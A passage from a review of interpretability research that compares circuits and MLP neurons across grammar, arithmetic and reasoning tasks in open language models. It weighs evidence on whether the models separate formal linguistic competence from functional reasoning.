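Among the functional tasks, those with Mary and John, boxes and colored objects require the model to keep track of a situation. The greater-than task tests formal reasoning, and the capitals task tests world knowledge. Hanna and colleagues left out the sound patterns of language because they could not test them in models that only read text. They also left out social reasoning because models generally did badly at it. This second omission is more serious, because reasoning about other minds has its own network in the brain.

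The models were Llama-3 8B, Mistral-v0.3 7B, OLMo 7B, Gemma-2 2B and a 7B version of Qwen, the largest that the circuit-finding method could handle with the available memory and computing power. All five were *base models*, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Hanna and colleagues did not test instruction-tuned models, but they expect similar results because earlier work found that instruction tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits.

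For each task and model, they scored the edges using 500 examples, then looked for the smallest set of top-scoring edges with at least 85% faithfulness.

The models were less reliable on the functional tasks, exceeding 90% accuracy in only 14 of 30 task-model pairs, compared with 21 of 25 for the formal tasks. OLMo answered only 42% of the entity-tracking questions correctly. When a model does a task poorly, a circuit that recovers 85% of its performance may provide little evidence of how a model does the task well.

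Part of this gap comes from the scoring. For agreement, pronouns, negative polarity and the greater-than task, a model only had to give more probability to right answers than to wrong ones. For the other tasks, the right answer had to be its top prediction, so a model could be marked wrong for continuing "John gave milk to" with "the" or "his", which are both reasonable. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that GPT-2 Medium, a much weaker model, gave the right name more probability than the wrong one every time. The low scores on the Mary and John task are therefore probably less of a problem than those on entity tracking.

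### How much the circuits overlap

The median IoU over all pairs of tasks was 0.11. It was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, and 0.11 both for pairs of functional tasks and for pairs with one of each.

These values are well above chance. Besides the hypergeometric test, Hanna and colleagues used a comparison with more realistic dummy circuits. To build each dummy, they gave every edge a random score from a distribution in which a few edges score far above the rest, kept as many top edges as the real circuit had, and pruned the dead ends. Most real circuits had an IoU below 0.02 with their dummies. This baseline is better than a purely random draw, but it still treats every edge as equally likely to be important, whereas in a real model some edges may matter to nearly every task.

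An IoU of 0.11 also indicates more similarity than it might seem. In Llama-3 8B, Hanna and colleagues compared the greater-than task with two variants, about a range of prices and a rising series of numbers. The three tasks are almost the same, yet their circuits had IoUs of only 0.25 to 0.31. The highest value in the main experiment was 0.43, for the two capital-city tasks, and the three situation-tracking tasks averaged 0.27.

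Merullo and colleagues had already found that two of these tasks overlap because the model can solve them with nearly the same procedure. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for the Mary and John task and the colored objects task shared 25 of their 32 most important attention heads. Both circuits detect a repeated word, use it to select an earlier word, and copy that word into the answer. The main difference is that the model uses the repetition of "John" to rule out a name and the repetition of "textbook" to identify which object to look up.

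If models had a single network for formal competence, as the brain seems to, grammar tasks would overlap at least as much as the situation-tracking tasks, which average 0.27. But the median overlap between formal tasks is 0.15, much closer to the 0.11 between formal and functional tasks. The low overlap between grammar and reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that models separate formal from functional competence.

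Differences in circuit size weaken this conclusion somewhat. Circuits of very unequal size cannot have a high IoU. For pronouns and hypernymy, the highest possible IoU is 0.40/4.75, or 0.08. Based on average circuit sizes, the limit is about 0.33 for a typical pair of formal tasks, 0.46 for a formal and a functional task, and 0.55 for two functional tasks. Formal pairs have the highest median overlap even though their limit is the lowest, so the medians probably understate how much grammar circuits have in common.

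Hanna and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to group tasks whose circuits had similar patterns of overlap with the other circuits. Agreement, negative polarity and the wug test formed a group, but greater-than was the next task to join it. Hypernymy joined the three situation-tracking tasks.

Hypernymy may test world knowledge, which would explain its position. Comparing two years is clearly a functional task, however, so its place among the grammar tasks remains unexplained. Circuit size may partly explain how the tasks group, because hypernymy and the three situation-tracking tasks have the four largest circuits, and large circuits tend to overlap with the rest in similar ways.

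A single unit in a model can also serve several unrelated purposes. Two circuits might share an attention head that does one thing for grammar and another for reasoning, and the IoU would count this as overlap. Hanna and colleagues did not correct for such cases. They argue that brain imaging studies have no safeguard against them either and still find a separate language network, so models should meet the same standard.

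### Whether the overlap comes from reading the question

All the functional tasks in the main experiment use language, so functional circuits might contain grammar circuits. Hanna and colleagues tested this first with recall.

Most of the other circuits contained much of the agreement and pronoun circuits, but these two are the smallest in the study, which inflates their recall. Functional circuits covered less of the negative polarity and hypernymy circuits. The hypernymy circuit covered many of the functional circuits well, but they covered it poorly, the opposite of what would happen if functional circuits contained formal ones. Functional circuits therefore do not generally contain formal ones, though recall depends too much on circuit size to rule out a small shared core.

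In the second test, Hanna and colleagues rewrote every functional task in a bare notation instead of sentences and ran the new versions in Llama-3 8B, the most capable of the five models. For example, "1842 < 18" replaced the sentence about the war, and a list of colored objects followed by "textbook:" replaced the question about the table. In most of the tasks, the prompt also included a solved example to show the model what to do. If the sentences had caused the overlap with grammar circuits, removing them should have eliminated it, but the overlap stayed low and above zero, much as before.

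These versions still contain words, and knowledge of words is part of formal competence. To answer "orange" after "textbook:", for example, a model must recognize an adjective and the noun it belongs to. Two additional tasks avoid most of this problem. *Math* consists of problems such as "25 + 3 =", and *Echo* requires the model to repeat the last of four random tokens. Their circuits had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits, only slightly below the usual value between formal and functional circuits. The Math circuit also overlapped little with the greater-than circuit, although both tasks involve numbers.

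### The MLP blocks that every circuit shares

The overlap may instead consist of general processing that any task needs, such as assembling words from tokens. Separate formal and functional systems could still exist after that stage, just as reading and looking at pictures both rely on the visual system. If so, the shared edges should be concentrated in the early layers.

Hanna and colleagues therefore looked at the edges that appeared in every circuit of a model. These edges occurred at all depths. On average, 69% of them ran from one MLP block to another, and only 1% connected two attention heads, although the models have far more attention heads than MLP blocks. Every MLP block was in every circuit. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone".

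They then removed the shared network and measured the overlap again. The circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. They must have removed more than the edges common to every circuit. Those common edges can make up at most 0.40% of a model's edges, the size of the smallest circuit, and removing that many could not halve a hypernymy circuit that contains 4.75%.

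Hanna and colleagues conclude that the backbone is the main source of the overlap but not the only one. That may be true of the number of shared edges, but the proportion shared hardly changed when the backbone was removed, because the circuits also became smaller. The backbone therefore does not explain why particular tasks resemble each other, and removing it does not reveal a grammar network.

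It is also unclear what the backbone does. Comparing clean and corrupted inputs cancels out any processing that is the same for both, so the shared MLP blocks must be passing on something that differs between, say, "keys" and "key". They might carry out different steps for different tasks or mostly relay information.

Two tasks may also use different neurons within the same MLP block. Li and Subramani found that removing a circuit made of whole components hurt performance on other tasks as much as on its own, while removing a circuit made of neurons mainly hurt performance on its own task. So the shared blocks are weak evidence that grammar and reasoning share a mechanism.

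### Running one task on another task's circuit

Cross-task faithfulness was more favorable to the hypothesis. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional tasks, but between a formal and a functional task it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

The values within each group are higher but still very small. Suppose a model scores 4 on clean agreement sentences and −4 on corrupted ones. A typical circuit from another formal task, with a faithfulness of 0.11, would recover about a tenth of the performance, raising the score to about −3.1. The model would still clearly prefer the wrong verb. A circuit from a functional task would leave the score between about −3.9 and −3.6.

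Circuit size partly explains how well a circuit transfers to other tasks. The circuits for hypernymy and colored objects transferred best, and both are large. But the entity-tracking circuit did not transfer as well as the colored-objects circuit, even though it is larger.

Clustering showed the division between formal and functional tasks more clearly. Hanna and colleagues measured how well every circuit performed each task, then grouped the tasks with similar results. All five formal tasks formed one group, greater-than and the three situation-tracking tasks formed another, and the two capital-city tasks formed a third. The separate capital-city group is consistent with the hypothesis, which does not require functional tasks to group together. Hypernymy, which had looked functional when judged by shared edges, was now grouped with the grammar tasks.

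Five tasks chosen in advance are unlikely to form their own cluster by chance. But two tasks can have similar profiles even if neither task's circuit can do the other task, so the clustering shows only that the same circuits tend to help with all the formal tasks, and they may not help much. The formal tasks also share features that have little to do with grammar as a whole. For example, agreement and the wug test both depend on the difference between singular and plural, so they would look related if a model reused one signal for number.

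### Whole components and single dimensions

Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with circuits made of whole components instead of edges, and again with circuits made of much smaller units. They call these smaller units neurons, but each is one number in the output of an attention head or MLP block, not a hidden MLP neuron.

To score a component *u*, they replaced the gradient at the receiving end of an edge with the gradient at the component's own output:

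score(u) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵤM(s)

Without the final addition in the dot product, each product is the score of a single output dimension.

The circuits were much larger at both levels, containing 14% to 37% of a model's components, depending on the task, or 12% to 40% of the output dimensions. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, so IoU values at different levels are not comparable. Two random sets that each contain a quarter of the units have an expected IoU of about 0.14, compared with about 0.01 for sets that each contain 2%.

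Within each level, overlap again did not distinguish formal circuits as a group. Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks more sharply than it had with edges. Among component circuits, those for agreement and negative polarity performed relatively well on each other's tasks, as did those for the wug and pronoun tasks. With output dimensions, transfer among formal tasks was more general. Clustering put all the formal tasks together at both levels. Size alone cannot explain why formal circuits transferred mainly to formal tasks, because larger circuits would be expected to transfer better to every task.

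Grammar circuits can perform each other's tasks without sharing an unusual number of units, probably because a few shared units contribute heavily to performance. Kisako and colleagues reused three of the formal tasks and also found relatively good transfer among them. They suggest that a small set of edges may play a large part in several tasks. They caution against inferring independent mechanisms from low overlap, because IoU counts these edges the same as marginal ones.

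All these patterns held when Hanna and colleagues raised the faithfulness threshold from 85% to 90%, the only other value they tested. Circuit sizes were less stable. The average wug circuit shrank from 2.08% to 1.11% of the edges at the stricter threshold, which could not happen if both searches had scored the edges identically and found the smallest circuit that passed. This kind of noise may partly explain small differences in IoU, such as 0.15 versus 0.11, especially since the formal median comes from only ten pairs of tasks.

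### Which measure to trust

Measuring overlap is closer to what neuroscientists do when they locate the regions for two abilities and check whether they coincide. Hanna and colleagues nevertheless give more weight to cross-task faithfulness, because they think a good measure of similarity should reflect whether two tasks rely on the same units *to the same extent*. The direct way to measure this would be to compare the scores of all the edges, but EAP-IG ranks edges better than it measures their effects, and in pilot experiments such comparisons made all circuits look about equally similar. They therefore use cross-task faithfulness, which favors the most important edges.

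The greater-than task supports their argument. Its circuit shares very few edges with the circuit for the bare version, "1842 < 18", but performs that version almost perfectly. Both versions require the same comparison, so cross-task faithfulness is a more believable measure than edge overlap here.

But the measure gives higher scores to circuits that leave out units that work against the right answer. Merullo and colleagues mention attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of every name they attend to, perhaps to prevent overconfident predictions. EAP-IG keeps such heads when it builds the circuit for the Mary and John task, but a circuit built for another task may lack them and so score higher on this one. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it acceptable, since formal circuits that shared only the helpful units would still count as a formal network.

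They conclude that models have a loose collection of formal mechanisms. Circuits drawn from it do better on formal tasks than other circuits, but no single task needs the whole collection, and different parts of it may solve the same task. They compare this to *degeneracy* in the brain, where different neural circuits can produce the same behavior. They note that degeneracy is usually evidence against modules, because a module should be necessary for its task as well as sufficient.

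The edge-level results give little evidence for several solutions, because a circuit that recovers a tenth of a task's performance is not an alternative way of doing the task. The component-level results fit the idea better, since the circuits for agreement and negative polarity can partly substitute for each other. Even at that level, Hanna and colleagues tested only whether a circuit from one task is sufficient for another. They did not remove the grammar circuits to see whether the model could still reason, which would have been the closest equivalent to the evidence from aphasia.

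The functional group raises a different problem. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that the study found "some degree of separation", but objects that its single functional category combines abilities handled by different brain systems. The medians for functional tasks do pool results from recalling a capital, comparing two years and remembering what is in a box. Because the study includes only one formal reasoning task, it cannot show whether grammar is separate from reasoning in general or just from comparing years.

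## Grammar against arithmetic in matched tasks

The tasks Hanna and colleagues compared differ in many ways besides the ability they test, including vocabulary and type of answer. The researchers included simple sums only as a side check. Arithmetic allows a stricter comparison because sums have nested structure, as sentences do, and the same sum can be written in digits or in words.

The expression "3 × 4 + 8" has the structure [3 × 4] + 8, because the multiplication is done first. "The strong bear sleeps" has a similar structure, because "strong" combines with "bear" before the pair combines with "sleeps". In "8 + 4 × 3" and "the bear deeply sleeps", the inner groups ("4 × 3" and "deeply sleeps") come second. A model with one mechanism for grouping parts could use it for both arithmetic and sentences. Overlap between grammar and reasoning is therefore more likely here than almost anywhere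 else, so a clean separation would be stronger evidence for distinct circuits.

It is unclear whether people have such a shared mechanism. Nakai and Okanoya (2018), in *Neural Evidence of Cross-domain Structural Interaction between Language and Arithmetic*, scanned 20 students who saw a sentence and a sum, in either order. Part of the frontal lobe that includes Broca's area responded less to the pair when both items had the same structure, as brain areas tend to do when something repeats. But the whole-brain effect appeared only at a lenient statistical threshold, and the students were no faster on matching pairs. Other experiments, such as Pozniak, Hemforth and Scheepers (2018), in *Cross-Domain Priming From Mathematics to Relative-Clause Attachment*, test whether the structure of a sum influences how people interpret or complete the next sentence. Tooley and Dawkins (2026), in *A lack of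 robust cross-domain structural priming effects*, tried to replicate an influential result of this kind with 119 students online and 154 in person. They found no significant effect, and the combined data weighed against one.

### Ten tasks from shared materials

Kisako and colleagues compared ten tasks in Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, and Qwen3 8B, 4B and 1.7B. They used EAP-IG with 500 pairs of clean and corrupted inputs per task. Every sum had three numbers.

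| Task | Prompt (answer) | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | "The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is" (5) | 67–96% |
| Sums in words | "The answer to two times one plus three equals is" (five) | 41–85% |
| Word problems | "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day …" (18) | 11–37% |
| Spelling out | "The spelled-out form of 2 * 1 + 3 = is" (two times one plus three) | 100% |
| Writing in digits | The reverse of spelling out | 100% |
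| Parsing expressions | "The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 is" (2 * 5) | 61–100% |
| Parsing sentences | "The head word of the lowest constituent of the sentence 'many students study' is" (students) | 75–95% |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | 43–100% |
| Gendered pronouns | "The mother cried because" (she) | 79–93% |
| Hypernymy | "Roses, and other" (flower) | 30–99% |

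Qwen3-1.7B scored lowest on both agreement and hypernymy, so its circuits for these tasks are a poor guide to how a competent model handles grammar. None of the models did well on word problems.

Kisako and colleagues defined a circuit in three ways: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, or the smallest set with faithfulness above 0.85. Arithmetic and grammar remained broadly separate in Qwen3-8B under all three definitions. The next table shows cross-task faithfulness for the 2.5% circuits in that model. Each row is a circuit, and each column is the task it was tested on.

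| Circuit | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Parsing expressions | Parsing sentences | Agreement | Hypernymy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Parsing expressions | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
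| Parsing sentences | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Hypernymy | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The circuits for sums are almost useless for agreement and hypernymy, so calculation does not seem to depend on the circuits for grammar. The agreement circuit, however, recovers 0.24 of performance on sums in digits, as much as the expression-parsing circuit does and 40% of what the sums circuit recovers. It may contain general-purpose edges that help with many tasks. The separation is much clearer in Gemma-2 2B, where the grammar circuits recover less than 0.1 of performance on sums.

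### The same sum in digits, in words and without calculation

In Qwen3-8B, the circuit found for sums in words ("two times one plus three") handles sums in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") as well as the circuit found for digits does, which suggests that vocabulary does not determine the circuit. The results are similar in Llama-3.1 8B, where the two circuits recover 0.52 and 0.58. The gap is larger in Gemma-2 2B, which gets most sums in words wrong, with the circuits recovering 0.26 and 0.41.

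Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, reached a similar conclusion with individual MLP neurons in three Llama models. They identified the neurons that mattered most for two-number sums in each of three formats (symbols, word problems and Python code) and kept those common to all three. Disabling these shared neurons quickly degraded performance in every format, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

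They also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. However, these neurons are in the second half of the model, and from layer 19 a simple classifier can usually read off the answer, so the copied activations may supply a finished answer rather than repair the calculation.

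The stages before the calculation differ more between formats. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) built a pared-down version of Llama-3 8B in which only the last token collects information from other tokens, and only in two middle layers. It reproduced all of the full model's correct answers on prompts such as "The sum of 3 and 4 is", but almost none of them on short word problems or Python code. The model apparently needs extra machinery to process a story or a program before it can do the sum.

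In the next control, Kisako and colleagues tested two abilities, calculating and spelling out, on the same expressions with the same corrupted partners. In Qwen3-8B, the circuits for spelling out and for writing in digits were almost interchangeable, with cross-task faithfulness of 0.94 and 0.97. The circuit for sums in digits recovered only 0.40 of performance on spelling out, so using the same expressions is not enough to produce the same circuit.

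But the spelling-out circuit recovered 0.48 of performance on sums, four fifths of what the sums circuit recovered. Kisako and colleagues suspect that spelling out needs far fewer than 2.5% of the edges and that the surplus edges happen to help with sums. When they switched to the smallest circuits with a faithfulness above 0.85, transfer from spelling out fell. This fits their explanation, though smaller circuits usually transfer less to any task.

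The main experiments also score only the first token of each answer. A model only has to turn "2" into "two" to begin spelling out "2 * 1 + 3", so the control effectively compares a calculation with the conversion of one number. Kisako and colleagues rescored the existing circuits on complete answers in Qwen3-8B and found broadly similar results for spelling out, but they did not use complete answers to search for new circuits.

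### Parsing sentences and parsing expressions

The two parsing tasks are the most direct test of a shared mechanism for structure. The sentences have nearly the same form as those in the brain study by Nakai and Okanoya. In "many students study", the inner group is "many students", so the answer is "students". In "students often study", the inner group is "often study", so the answer is "study". The corrupted input for arithmetic expressions moves the multiplication to the other side, so "6 + 2 * 5" becomes "6 * 2 + 5".

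Neither circuit transferred well to the other task. In Qwen3-8B, the expression-parsing circuit recovered 0.14 of performance on sentences, and the sentence-parsing circuit recovered 0.18 on expressions. In Llama-3.1 8B, the figures were 0.26 and 0.12. Kisako and colleagues found no clear evidence of a shared circuit, even in a comparison designed to favor one.

The failure to transfer between the two parsing tasks is weak evidence about whether the mechanism behind agreement also handles the structure of sums, because the sentence-parsing task may not engage the model's ordinary grammar. It asks a question about linguistics, and a model can follow the structure of a sentence without being able to name its lowest constituent. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence-parsing circuit recovered −0.03 of performance on agreement and 0.05 on pronouns. It transferred much better to spelling out (0.47), perhaps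 because both tasks require the model to select an item from the prompt and copy it.

Expression parsing is hard to place as well. In the clustering analysis, its circuit did not group consistently with either the arithmetic or the grammar tasks. Circuits for agreement, pronouns and hypernymy all recovered more of the performance on expression parsing than the sentence-parsing circuit did. This was partly because only the first token was scored, which reduces the task to a choice between two numbers. When Kisako and colleagues scored the complete answer ("2 * 5"), these three circuits did worse, which separated expression parsing more clearly from grammar.

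### How far the models agree

Kisako and colleagues grouped the tasks in each model by how well their circuits performed all ten tasks, then compared the groupings with the *adjusted Rand index*. For two models, the index counts the pairs of tasks that both models put together or both keep apart, and corrects for chance:

ARI = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

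The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. Its average over the ten pairs of models was 0.63 with two groups, 0.58 with three, 0.45 with four, 0.59 with five and 0.55 with six. Individual pairs ranged from 0.20 to 1.

The models agree moderately overall, but some pairs agree much more than others. Kisako and colleagues compared the full clustering trees. The trees for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2 2B had correlations of 0.95 or more with each other, while the tree for Llama-3.1 8B had correlations of only 0.45 to 0.59 with the others. The division between arithmetic and grammar is more stable than the finer groupings, so the result for expression parsing is weak evidence.

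### Separate representations and separate circuits

*On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, took an approach closer to brain imaging. The group recorded the list of numbers that represents the last token of each input and trained a linear classifier, which looks for a flat boundary between two sets of points, to tell language from arithmetic. The language inputs were texts in five languages and questions such as "What is the atomic number of hydrogen?", which have numerical answers but require no calculation. The arithmetic inputs were equations in digits and in words.

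In all three models, the classifier labeled every new example correctly at every layer after the initial embedding. But it also perfectly separated ordinary texts from questions about numbers, and equations in digits from equations in words. A classifier can use any consistent difference between inputs, so perfect accuracy is not evidence of two systems. Only the ordinary texts lacked an instruction to answer in numbers, which would make them easier to identify but cannot explain how the classifier separated the number questions from the equations.

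*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that the same expression has similar representations in a model's middle layers whether it is written in digits or in English words, but similar representations can still be separable.

Word problems show why studying representations and studying circuits can lead to different conclusions. The 2025 classifier grouped word problems with language at every layer, although solving them requires arithmetic. In the later study, the circuit for sums written in digits recovered 0.80 of Qwen3-8B's performance on word problems. The classifier responds to whatever distinguishes the inputs, including the story in a word problem. The circuit comparison changes only the numbers in the story, so it is better evidence about calculation but misses much of how the model reads the problem.

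For the same reason, a circuit for sums omits whatever the model uses to recognize a sum, since the corrupted input is also a sum. Representations can show that the model recognizes sums, but not whether it uses that recognition or whether the same weights process both kinds of input. Kisako and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that claims about separate abilities would need interventions that damage one ability and spare the other.

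### Whether models need to parse sums

Kisako and colleagues tentatively suggest that the separation arises because a model may not work through a sum step by step, and so would not need a parser that it could share with language. It may instead use a *bag of heuristics*, an idea from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024).

Nikankin and colleagues studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models. In Llama-3 8B, about 200 MLP neurons per layer in the second half of the model, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within some interval. Each adds a little to the score of the right answer, and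 together they make it the top prediction.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the sums that pattern applied to by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The remaining patterns still supported the right answer.

This is good evidence about how models calculate, though not everyone agrees that they rely only on heuristics. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that models represent numbers as points on a helix and combine two helices to produce the sum. Both accounts concern sums of two numbers, which have no nested structure to parse, so neither can show how a model decides which operation to do first in "2 + 3 × 3".

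Evidence from longer sums is mixed. Mamidanna and colleagues found that a pared-down version of Llama-3 8B solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model solved. The pared-down version cannot add the first two numbers at an earlier token and pass on the total, so the model does not need to work from left to right through the text. But the three-number tasks used only addition and subtraction, which never require a multiplication to be done first, and the model could still compute the answer in stages across its layers at the last token.

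Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, tested Llama-3.2 3B on problems that mix operations. They converted the model's internal state at each layer into a prediction, to see whether the intermediate result (9 in "2 + 3 × 3") appeared before the answer (11). The intermediate result was the top prediction at some layer in 63.6% of the 4,401 problems the model got right. A classifier given an operator's representation could also tell with 100% accuracy whether that operator came first or second in the calculation. In some examples, swapping a few dimensions between the "+" and "×" representations pushed the model toward the answer it would get by calculating in the wrong order.

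With numbers this small, some of the intermediate results may have appeared by coincidence. Even so, the swaps suggest that the model uses information about the order of operations, so models probably do parse sums to some extent. Arithmetic could still be separate from grammar, because a model could parse expressions with machinery that it does not use for sentences, as the men with aphasia who could still calculate may have done.

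## Neuron overlap and ablation across 46 tasks in larger models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues compared 46 tasks from four domains that people seem to handle in different parts of the brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used much larger models than the earlier circuit studies did. Tasks from the same domain relied on many of the same MLP neurons, while tasks from different domains shared few. Interfering with the neurons for one language task impaired performance on other language tasks but barely affected reasoning. This is the clearest evidence so far that language models separate formal from functional competence, but some tasks within each domain are so alike that they would probably share neurons whether or not models separate the domains.

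### Four domains and six models

Han and colleagues chose the four domains to match four networks in the human brain. Every task consists of pairs of clean and corrupted inputs with different answers.

| Domain | Brain network | Tasks | Clean input (answer) | Corrupted input (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | 8 | "The actresses" (stand) | "The actress" (stands) |
| Formal reasoning | Multiple demand network | 20 | "132 - 129 =" (3) | "130 - 129 =" (1) |
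| Physical reasoning | Physical reasoning network | 9 | A hollow rubber duck dropped in the bath (floats) | A heavy iron chain dropped in a pool (sinks) |
| Social reasoning | Theory of mind network | 9 | "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?" (joyful) | "lost" for "won" (sad) |

The formal tasks consist of nine on arithmetic, four on logic, and seven on computer code and simple algorithms such as sorting. The social tasks cover emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and moral judgments, and have no counterpart in the study by Hanna and colleagues.

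The six models are all instruction-tuned and have between 24 and 123 billion parameters: Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, OLMo-2-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Large-123B. Han and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right answer to both the clean and the corrupted input, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. They used a task in a model only if the model got at least 60% of the pairs right, and then kept only the pairs it got right. Qwen2.5-72B met this threshold on all 46 tasks and OLMo-2-32B on 35.

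Average accuracy was between 81% and 85% in every domain. This removes a weakness of the earlier comparison, in which models did much worse on the functional tasks than on the formal ones.

### Which neurons the tasks share

To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching on individual MLP neurons. They measured the scores at the last token before the answer, summed them over all the task's examples, and kept only neurons that push the model toward the right answer. From these they selected the highest-scoring 0.1%, which gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

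The average overlap (IoU) was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 460 when they are in the same domain and about 120 when they are not. Two random sets of that size would share about two neurons. The domains are therefore far from completely separate, though random sets are a weak baseline.

Across the six models, neuron overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high within domains as across them. Han and colleagues tested this difference by shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times. In every model, no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one.

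An algorithm also sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps, without the domain labels. The groups matched the four domains closely, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, though a few tasks must have landed in the wrong group.

Language was the most distinct domain. Its tasks overlapped by 9.9% on average with each other and by only 1.0% with tasks in other domains. In the edge circuits of Hanna and colleagues, by contrast, grammar tasks overlapped hardly more with each other than with functional tasks. The results probably differ partly because the unit of analysis here is much smaller.

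### Interfering with another task's neurons

Shared neurons need not do important work for both tasks. Han and colleagues therefore tested whether the neurons selected for one task affect performance on another. With hypernymy as the source task and subject–verb agreement as the target task, the procedure is as follows:

1. Select the top 0.1% of neurons for hypernymy.
2. Run the model on a corrupted agreement input, "The actress", and save the activations of those neurons.
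3. Run the model on the clean input, "The actresses", but replace the activations of the hypernymy neurons with the saved ones.
4. Check whether the model still chooses "stand", and measure how far its accuracy on agreement falls over all the examples.

They repeated this for every pair of different tasks. They left out the effect of a task's own neurons on that task, which would be large almost by definition.

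Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The next table gives the averages for each domain.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Its neurons' effect on other tasks in the domain | Its neurons' effect on other domains | Other domains' neurons' effect on it |
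|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | −20.4 points | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | −32.0 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | −16.0 | −4.1 | −4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | −7.9 | −2.0 | −3.7 |

The result for language has the form of a double dissociation. Interfering with the neurons for a language task lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on tasks in other domains by less than half a point. Interfering with the neurons for reasoning lowered scores on language tasks by even less.

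The overall average loss of 25.9 points overstates the typical effect because the 20 formal tasks account for about two thirds of the within-domain pairs and show the largest losses. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average loss of about 19 points.

The evidence for a distinct group is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating the neurons for one social task hurt other social tasks more than tasks in other domains, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Social tasks were also not hurt significantly more by ablating each other's neurons than by ablating neurons from other domains (p = 0.15). The neurons for different social tasks did overlap significantly, which is some evidence that these tasks form a group, but there is little evidence that the shared neurons matter much.

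### Whether the models can reason without their language neurons

The choice of replacement activations helps explain why the language neurons have only a small effect on reasoning. When the target task is the question about Ali, these activations come from a sentence that has "lost" instead of "won" but is otherwise identical. Both sentences have the same grammar, so the model still has all the grammatical information it needs.

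The main experiment therefore shows that the language neurons do not carry the information that decides between "joyful" and "sad", but it can't show that the model could answer the question without them. Testing that requires removing what the neurons contribute to both sentences.

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with mean ablation and zero ablation. Each cell of the next table gives the loss on other tasks in the same domain, then the loss on tasks in other domains, both in percentage points.

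| Neurons ablated | Values from the corrupted input | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Reasoning was also largely unaffected in these tests. Setting the language neurons to zero lowered scores in the other domains by only 0.7 points on average. This is better evidence of independence than the main result, because a zeroed neuron can't pass on any grammatical information.

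But the losses within each domain also shrank. The language effect fell from 19.6 points to 6.2 with average values. Han and colleagues explain that values from the corrupted input push the model toward the wrong answer, while the other two methods only remove information. Without the information in these neurons, the model could still do most of the language tasks, so it must have been relying on other neurons too.

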